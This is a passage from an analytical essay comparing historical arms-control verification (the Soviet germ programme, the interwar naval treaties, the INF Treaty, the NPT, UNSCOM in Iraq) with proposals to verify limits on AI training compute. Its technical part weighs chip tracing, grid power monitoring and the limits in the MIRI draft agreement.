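Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who influenced American nuclear policy for decades, thought that better verification would not remove the main obstacle to arms control. According to *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020), Gray concluded in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". He argued that states arm because of political quarrels with long histories that a treaty cannot alter. In his view, the hostility that makes limits desirable also stops rivals from agreeing to limits that matter. If the hostility ends, they can agree to limits but no longer have much need for them.

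Gray's argument remains influential among opponents of arms control. Michaela Dodge, who co-wrote one of the main attacks on an AI treaty, has since published a history of arms control, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), whose foreword presents it as a successor to Gray's books. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) applies the paradox to China and Russia. Trachtenberg argues that both want to overturn the order the United States wants to preserve, so they cannot share the American idea of stability. The United States needs no such treaty with Britain or France. Trachtenberg objects to negotiating with China but not to talking to it.

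Rivals can agree without sharing goals, so the weak step in the argument is the claim that shared goals must come first. Rivals need only prefer the same deal, and their reasons may differ. John D. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons for signing: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. He argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one of them. The American supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences pursued all three. A War on the Rocks analysis of a broader range of agreements likewise found that states can limit arms whether relations are tense or good.

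The other half of the paradox is also doubtful, because friendlier relations had not eliminated the superpowers' strategic nuclear weapons. As the Cold War was ending, Bunn wrote in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that the treaty then under negotiation would leave each superpower with about as many of these weapons as when the talks began in 1982.

Gray could answer that treaties between enemies last only as long as the politics allow, and there is good evidence for that. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several treaties with stabilising the competition between East and West, but also notes that most of them had ended before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Still, "impossible or unimportant" is too convenient a verdict, because Gray could cite any agreement that fails as proof and dismiss any that survives as unimportant. The paradox is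 more useful as a warning that the parties may value an agreement less, or more selectively, than its supporters do.

### The historical cases in these terms

The BWC at first fits the top row of the table of invented cases, because it had no inspections and banned a weapon of little proven value. After March 1980, when American intelligence had strong evidence of a breach, the Soviet case looks more like the second row, because nobody used that evidence to punish Moscow.

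Versailles belonged in the second row almost from the beginning because it lacked a penalty that Britain and France were prepared to impose. The false tonnages reported after 1935 are harder to place because detection failed, but Britain also had its own reasons to preserve the agreement.

None of the rows covers Japan's withdrawal from the Washington system. Tokyo announced it, so the chance of detection was 100%, and the treaty permitted it, so the penalty under the treaty was zero. The first formula does not help here, but the timing condition still applies. Like early detection, a notice period gives the other parties time to prepare before the limits end. Japan gave two years' notice, but the Americans took much longer than that to respond, mostly because of American domestic politics.

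An AI agreement would need a penalty agreed in advance, as well as monitoring, to guard against Soviet-style cheating. It would also need a notice period at least as long as it takes to restart suspended work, in case a party withdraws as Japan did.

### Divided governments and mistaken beliefs

These formulas treat a state as having one set of interests. That was often untrue in the historical cases, and Captain Lohmann's secret naval funds are the plainest example. An agency can receive most of the gain from cheating while the rest of the country bears most of the penalty. In the low-value weapon example, with detection at 20%, the state as a whole would comply because it weighs 8 in gain against 10 in penalty. But an agency that gets the whole gain and bears only a tenth of the penalty weighs 8 against 1, so a treaty that deters the government could fail to deter the agency.

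The people who judge the value of a limit also change, as they did in the Japanese navy between 1930 and 1934. Even a government that wants to comply may fail to control its forces. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. That restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.

Deterrence depends on how likely a potential cheater thinks detection is and what penalty it expects, and Japan's admirals misjudged the penalty. Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms, in which an innocent state looks guilty, although they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain. Iraq was a false alarm. American officials took its resistance to inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and this mistake contributed to a war.

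Inspections may sometimes help when a government is divided, because they give leaders information about their own side. Coe and Vaynman write that during the missile talks of the 1980s, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed foreign inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them.

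## Comparison with other arms agreements

The Soviet biological weapons programme and interwar naval cheating became standard examples because they went so badly, whereas a treaty that both sides kept is less useful as a warning. Any estimate of how likely a rival is to cheat on AI limits depends partly on how often states cheat on arms agreements in general, which is hard to find out.

### Why the record is hard to read

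Critics of arms control naturally pick the worst failures, which makes cheating look larger and more common than it usually is. Smithson puts the staff of Iraq's secret germ weapons programme in the 1980s at about 500, less than a hundredth of the usual estimate for the Soviet programme.

Known cases may, however, understate how common cheating is, because some violations may never have been discovered. Historians know a great deal about German, Japanese and Soviet cheating because Germany and Japan lost a war and the Soviet Union collapsed. A violator that stayed in power and kept its archives shut might never be found out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that few nuclear programmes can have stayed hidden, because states want the deterrence and prestige that come from announcing a bomb. Of the ten states that have acquired one, only Israel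 and South Africa were slow to say so. That argument is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but Moscow never announced its germ weapons, and a government could use an AI model for hacking or research without revealing that the model exists.

States also tend to sign limits they already mean to keep, as Costlow argued about the Washington naval conference. This makes compliance look better than it would be under a limit that forced them to change their plans. The American-Russian treaty of 2002 on long-range nuclear weapons is an example. American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections had lapsed, but expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain. Russia's compliance with that treaty is almost no evidence that China would keep an AI limit it wanted to exceed. Supporters of AI limits should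 probably worry about this bias more than the others.

Compliance and strong inspections also tend to occur together, because a government that plans to cheat has a reason to keep inspectors out. Compliance under inspection therefore doesn't prove that the inspections caused it.

Statistics do not solve these problems. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, though the zero may depend on definitions, since a 2006 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Central Asia requires its members to accept the strictest international nuclear inspections. These figures describe the agreements' terms, so they cannot show how often parties cheated. Even a count of known violations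 would leave out the ones that nobody found.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) wrote case studies of five arrangements: nuclear safeguards, the START nuclear treaties, the chemical weapons ban, the BWC, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. For each, they described its purpose, powers and governance, and a case of non-compliance. Because they looked for non-compliance in every agreement, their study cannot show how common it is.

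The problems with arms agreements vary. Iran and the Soviet Union ran secret programmes. Russia openly stopped nuclear inspections and is accused of blocking updates to the control lists under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Syria used chemical weapons in a war and lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The Soviet case supports this conclusion, but the Syrian case supports it less because the convention already had an inspectorate with wide powers.

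### American and Soviet missiles

Baker's study is the most useful for judging whether a determined rival could build far more than a treaty allows. It reviews the treaty texts and compliance record of three kinds of nuclear agreement. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow had extensive inspections: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010. Each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles and other delivery vehicles, and the other side checked using satellites and 10 to 28 inspections a year. Inspectors mostly counted items and measured their length. They visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find any others.

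Baker found no case under these treaties in which either side is widely thought to have secretly kept weapons far above the limits. This is encouraging, but Baker rightly calls the systems untested against cheating on that scale. Three treaties are also a very small sample. If each had a one-in-three chance of a massive secret build-up, and every build-up eventually came to light, there would still be about a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) of seeing none. The treaties are not really independent trials either, because the same two states signed all three.

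Earlier treaties relied on satellites and other national intelligence to verify compliance because Moscow rejected inspections as espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of building radars that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In 1989 Moscow admitted to one violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that American satellites had spotted in 1983. The Soviet Union had built it even though large fixed structures are easy to see.

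The one serious secret violation alleged under the three inspected treaties was of the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a new missile of the banned kind, which Russia denied. By Baker's account, the accusation came about five years after development began and two years before testing ended, and the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation much sooner. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty.

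Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, which seems fair if adequate means that Washington found the violation before Russia gained much from it. But the case is poor evidence for inspections. The INF Treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, after the thirteen years it provided for, so the United States had only its own intelligence to prove the violation. Finding the missile also did not restore compliance. After five years of complaints, the United States withdrew in 2019 and the treaty collapsed. Premise 2 of the argument against AI limits, that the other parties will not find out in time to respond, is therefore wrong about detection in this case but partly right about response.

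### Nuclear plants that nobody declared

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear plants to check that they comply. Baker found that in about fifty years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the standard inspections.

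Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, and the standard inspections missed them. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The negotiators of the early 1970s had designed the system around declared plants, apparently because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report any others and thought governments would never accept searches.

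After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places and, with some qualifications, to any suspect location. By 2023 Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it, so the stronger system has had little testing. Inspectors in Iran found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, which Iran struggled to explain. The system is also slow. For 60 of the 132 states covered in 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating whether undeclared nuclear work existed.

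Inspectors rarely found hidden sites by themselves. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they relied mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. (Wasil and colleagues credit an Iranian opposition group with exposing Iran's programme in 2002, but Baker cites analysts who think American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first.) Inspectors, in turn, could produce findings that other governments would believe, which an intelligence agency often cannot. Durns's doubts about American spying in China therefore matter even for an AI agreement with inspectors. An agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the 1970s mistake of covering only declared sites.

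No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the NPT, although seven pursued them as members. North Korea announced its withdrawal first.

### Searching for germ weapons in Iraq

Missiles are large and nuclear work leaves radioactive traces, but a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. The inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War came closest to testing whether inspectors can find one. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so its wartime arsenal did not clearly breach the treaty, though concealing it after the war violated the ceasefire terms.

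The Gulf War had already shown how little intelligence agencies knew by themselves. The American-led coalition bombed the sites its analysts suspected, so its target list is a fair guide to what they knew. Smithson reports that the analysts had failed to identify Al Hakam, a plant built specially to produce germ weapons, although it stood in the desert behind heavy security. The coalition did bomb a baby milk factory that had no part in the programme. It also struck 19 storage bunkers, none of which held Iraq's 157 filled bombs and 25 filled missile warheads.

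The UN Security Council then set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, with the right to inspect any site in Iraq. The United States gave it satellite pictures, as well as U-2 flights that the inspectors could schedule themselves. Iraq destroyed its germ weapons in secret before the inspectors could find them, and made its scientists sign a document that threatened them with execution if they talked. It passed Al Hakam off as a factory for animal feed protein and biological pesticide. From 1992 to 1996, under inspection, the plant did make about 40 tons of pesticide a year. Its chief technician claimed that the production line could have switched to anthrax within a week.

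Some inspectors knew from their first visit that the Iraqis were lying, but it took them four years to prove it. Their best evidence was that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, supposedly for hospitals that could have used only a small fraction of it. Iraqi officials could not account for the rest. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced germ warfare agents.

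Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan on 7 August 1995. It admitted loading the agents into bombs and missiles only after he defected. Smithson credits the inspectors with forcing Iraq's admissions that year, which is right about production, but Kamal deserves much of the credit for the admission about bombs and missiles.

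Smithson also thinks UNSCOM disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work. UNSCOM did show that inspectors can expose a hidden programme, but its inspectors had more access than any state would grant by treaty, and they needed four years to prove the existence of a programme with about 500 staff. Iraq had lost a war, could not sell its oil freely until the inspectors were satisfied, and faced the threat of further bombing. Neither the United States nor China would accept such terms. Iraq was also easier to investigate than the Soviet Union in one respect, because it bought its equipment and supplies abroad and left invoices, while the Soviet programme mostly supplied itself.

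The inspectors also helped correct false suspicions. American photo analysts at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their own. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, arranged joint sessions at which inspectors explained what they had seen, and the analysts' interpretations improved. The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. In 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that the germ weapons programme was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Its claim that Iraq had seven mobile production units rested on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found neither the units nor an active programme. A rival wrongly suspected of cheating on an AI agreement might therefore have reason to want inspectors.

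### The BWC protocol that failed

While UNSCOM was working in Iraq, diplomats in Geneva were trying to add inspections to the BWC. The protocol they negotiated from 1995 to 2001 would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, receive occasional visits, and permit investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concern about proprietary information. American officials also argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater.

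Both objections had some merit, but addressing one would make the other worse, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections and secrecy would predict. The experience in Iraq supports the American doubts about effectiveness, since the draft offered much weaker powers than UNSCOM had. But rejecting the draft left the treaty with no inspections.

Talks resumed in a working group that the parties agreed to set up in 2022. Its ninth session, in August 2026, made progress mainly on a proposed system for reviewing new science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Compliance and verification is one of seven areas on the group's agenda. After the session, only five negotiating days remained to finish a report for the 2027 review conference. Those five days began in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN secretary-general António Guterres urged the delegates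 to reach consensus that week, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported.

Even consensus would not bring inspections soon. The draft reports of December 2025 recommended a new working group on compliance and verification, so consensus would probably only allow negotiations to continue.

Trump's September 2025 proposal for an AI verification system faces the same obstacle. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that Washington has released few details and that no software can create inspection rights that the parties have not agreed to. AI could, however, read national reports, patents, budgets and procurement notices in many languages and alert human analysts to oddities, such as an active laboratory that has abruptly stopped publishing.

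American analysts looked for similar signs in Soviet journals before 1965 and found little. AI would search far more thoroughly, but it would still depend on what governments allow to become public. In 2025, 113 of the BWC's 189 parties submitted the voluntary annual reports. Only 39, about a fifth of all parties, made theirs public, so a system trained on public data would mostly scrutinise the states with the least to hide.

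### Leaving openly

The record of open withdrawals gives critics of AI limits more support. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties, including two on the environment. In five of the eight, a party has left or suspended its participation. Japan ended the Washington Treaty, North Korea left the NPT, Russia suspended New START, and the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. The United States also left the INF Treaty, so the country that leaves has often been the one these critics cast as the honest party.

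None of the eight treaties set conditions under which it would end because it had done its job. They mostly regulate what happens when a party wants to leave early. Several require it to cite "extraordinary events", and notice periods run from three months under the BWC to two years under the Washington Treaty. (Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three.)

Finke thinks an AI agreement needs a planned way to relax its limits, because the parties would be giving up large economic benefits and their view of the risks could change quickly. Finke's proposal assumes a cap on training compute that NATO members and China accept. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely exceed it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

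A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long, so signatories could respond if an outside state started to catch up. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% had one that short or shorter.

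A short notice period would help a rival inside the agreement just as much, if it had prepared its sites and designs beforehand. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Treaty in support. The treaty is an odd precedent for this, because it ended after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would terminate it.

The table sets the main agreements side by side. Some of the cheating it lists is alleged and not proved.

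| Agreement | Object limited | Inspection | Known cheating | How found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles (1919) | German armed forces | On site until 1927 | Widespread evasion | Inspectors, press, captured files | No effective penalty |
| Washington and London naval treaties | Warships | None | Overweight cruisers, mainly Japanese | Shipyard records; one Italian ship measured in port | Japan left by notice |
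| BWC (1972) | Germ weapons | None | Soviet programme | Accident, defectors, Russian admission | Shrank after the Soviet collapse; doubts remain |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | None; satellites | Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | Soviet admission; US left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Medium-range missiles | Extensive until 2001 | One banned missile, alleged | National intelligence means | US left in 2019 |
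| START I and New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Extensive | No large secret excess known | Russia refused inspections openly | New START expired in February 2026 |
| NPT, standard inspections | Nuclear material | Declared plants | Secret sites in four states | Mostly intelligence and war | Stronger inspections from the 1990s |
| NPT with Additional Protocol | Nuclear material | Declared and suspect sites | Undeclared work in Iran | Tips, then sampling | Unresolved when Baker wrote |
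| Gulf War ceasefire (1991) | Iraq's unconventional weapons | Anywhere in Iraq | Hidden germ programme | Import records, inspectors, a defector | Al Hakam destroyed in 1996 |
| Chemical weapons ban (in force 1997) | Chemical weapons | Routine and on suspicion | Syrian use | Attacks and investigations | Syria lost some treaty rights |

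## Technical estimates of how much AI computing could be hidden

Inspectors under the Cold War missile treaties counted missiles, and navies between the wars declared tonnage. Most proposals for limiting AI would count compute, or processing power. The R Street Institute says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. If that is true, it is a strong reason to accept premise 4 of the argument against AI limits, that AI work is at least as easy to hide as germ weapons or oversized warships were.

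### Compute as a counting unit

AI in fact has two units of this kind. The first measures hardware. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The second measures work. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total for a training run is:

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

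*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that about 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need two years to complete 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second at low numerical precision.

An overweight cruiser violated the naval treaties however it was used, so enforcing them required no measure of use. Whether a group of chips violates a training limit depends on the computation it runs, and a small group can do as much as a large one if it runs for longer. An AI agreement therefore needs a record of how chips are used as well as a count of them.

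*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why compute is better to count than the alternatives. (Mauricio Baker also wrote the study of nuclear verification discussed earlier.) Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and stored data take up too little space. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training the model.

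Compute is a proxy for capability, much as tonnage was for fighting power. A ton meant roughly the same thing in 1936 as in 1922, but the capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. This is a stronger objection to using compute as a unit than the claim that there is nothing to count.

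### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve on site |
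| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The ban is strict, because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

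Each government would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic for the smallest clusters, since under the schedule in an appendix to the draft, governments would not finish registering those until the second year. The schedule reasonably starts with the largest clusters, which could reach the banned amount soonest.

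According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, any party could request a short-notice "challenge" inspection, but an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve it unanimously. If so, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, as the Soviet Union could under the BWC. The draft partly makes up for this by also committing both countries to use their own intelligence agencies.

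A state that wanted to leave would give twelve months' notice. During that year the other states could act to ensure it did not keep the means of building superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. The naval treaties had no comparable provision, and Japan was free to design the *Yamato* during its notice period. A departing great power seems less likely to honour this provision than any other.

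### Chips without a known owner

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow, unlike that of the Soviet germ weapons programme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because the work is too complex and the plant too large. If they are right, inspectors could follow nearly every new chip from the factory.

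Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could be traced with more work, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

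That million is a judgement, not a count, and it accounts for the other chips by owner rather than by location. Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of all frontier chips, about three million, though its researchers looked only for the biggest sites. A million is best read as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster that could exist in secret today, not as evidence that anyone has built one.

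A million chips would be 5% of the total, less than the 7% to 10% by which Japan exceeded its declared cruiser tonnage. Such a share might be tolerable under an agreement that only tried to keep two rivals roughly level, as the naval treaties did, but not under the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the missing chips were all H100s and someone could connect them, they would pass the draft's 10²⁴ limit in under twenty minutes.

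Much smaller clusters could also pass it quickly. The table combines the detection estimates of Koopmanschap and Barten with training times from Scher and colleagues, who assume that chips run at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The times would be about 25% longer on Parshall's assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
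| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A major industrial site; difficult to conceal | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building; satellites mostly find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 117 days |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower. However, the evidence that satellites can detect data centres is thin and comes from one open-source classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

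These ratings assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site. If someone is, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", say Koopmanschap and Barten, who acknowledge that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

### A data centre with 100,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s gives a similar figure, 1.28 kW per chip or 128 MW in total.

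Other assumptions change the power estimate substantially. The chips alone, at 700 watts each, would draw 70 MW. Parshall assumes that servers run at 80% of their rating and adds 60% for cooling, for a total of 163 MW. Some newer liquid-cooled servers need half as much power for the same computing capacity, so they would reduce the 128 MW to about 66 MW.

By any of these figures, the site would use a very large amount of electricity. 130 MW would supply about 108,000 American homes at 1.2 kW each. Parshall estimates that, excluding data centres and cryptocurrency mines, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States average 150 MW or more. These are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters and semiconductor factories, all in heavily documented industries. A foreign government would almost certainly notice that a site of this size existed.

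An AI data centre could be mistaken for a cryptocurrency mine, because the two look similar from the electricity grid. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. But there are few enough sites that use this much power that inspectors could visit them all. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that it still makes aluminium.

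### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall also considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. With cooling it draws about 26 kW, as much as twenty homes, so it could not plausibly run on a household meter. Only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Most of those use much less at night, while AI training runs around the clock. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six typically averaged more than 90% of their peak demand.

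Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

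A small cluster that shares a meter with a large business is harder to find, because the meter shows only their combined power use and somebody would have to visit the site. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power that 16 chips would not stand out. Developers can also divide one training run among many small clusters, each of which trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. But this gives inspectors more chances to discover the project, since finding one site exposes it.

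To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of *k* secret sites among *N* candidates, inspectors need to visit about 3*N*/*k* of them, provided *k* is not very small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need 131 sites with 16 chips each. That means about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. Parshall's exact figures are close to this:

| Size of secret run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
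|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

On more pessimistic assumptions about where small clusters might be, the three runs would require roughly 40,000, 6,700 and 800 inspections a year. America's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these totals are feasible.

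However, the smallest run in the table is ten times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two sites with 16 chips could finish a run at the limit in two years. The same arithmetic then gives about 91,000 inspections a year, three times the workplace agency's total. Random inspections look practical for catching a large secret project but not for enforcing the draft's limit.

The study also counts a discovery at any time in the two years as a success. If the other parties need six months to respond, inspectors have only eighteen months to find a site and must work a third faster. Parshall assumes that inspectors never overlook a cluster once they are in the right building. If they missed half of the clusters, they would need about twice as many visits, or more for the smallest runs.

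The most important assumption is that nobody has falsified the meter readings. Parshall considers a government looking for secret projects by private companies at home, and leaves out electricity generated off the grid. A rival state checking on China would have to rely on Chinese readings, just as Meselson relied on Soviet medical data. The inspection numbers are therefore more useful for judging whether Washington could police American companies than whether it could detect secret Chinese projects.

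The 95% target is also a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, which seismologists could not determine. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### Checking what the chips do

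Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. Dodge and Hochberg write that the same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a phishing campaign at noon and help design proteins in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

A cap on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, avoids part of this problem. Inspectors would still need to tell training from inference (running a finished model), but the two differ physically. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could tell them apart by how a data centre's power use varies over time.

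Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but an outside link with only enough capacity for text. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run, because training requires groups to exchange far more data. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to read anyone's code.

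Baker and colleagues want to account for nearly all the working time of large numbers of chips. Operators would declare what they ran, and the other party would check that the declarations were true, that the declared work was allowed, and that no chips or chip time had been left out. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
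|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips produce signed records of the code and data they used | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings must match the declared work, parts of which inspectors run again | Unsolved technical problems; may need millions of sensors |
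| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and cyber operations | In use now; effectiveness unclear |

If each of the six layers independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 98%. That estimate is too optimistic, because three of the layers depend on people talking or letting something slip. Baker and colleagues point out that OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, all of them potential witnesses, but a state could divide up knowledge of an AI project as the Soviet institutes did. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

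The three technical layers are not ready. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research and development. One exception might be a tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years.

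Governments could already use satellites, spies, sales records, interviews and visits to declared sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that visits can often substitute for the missing technology. They are probably right, but visits bring back the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described.

Even good sensors would leave a margin of error. If they could measure the work of a declared data centre to within 5%, the margin at a site with 100,000 H100s would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Japan and Germany similarly concealed their extra tonnage in ships that everyone knew about. For an agreement with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, declared data centres may be a bigger problem than secret ones, although most work on undeclared compute concerns secret buildings.

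If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off while inspectors watch. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and it is technically reliable. But it would also stop the site's lawful services, so governments would be reluctant to demand it on weak evidence.

None of this deals with models that already exist. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using them, and Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without more training by using more computing time to reason about each problem. Dodge and Hochberg's objection still applies to the misuse of finished models.

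### Laboratory, warship and data centre

Daley places AI computing between fixed missiles, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, which is not. The comparison is more exact if it also includes interwar warships and separates large clusters from small ones.

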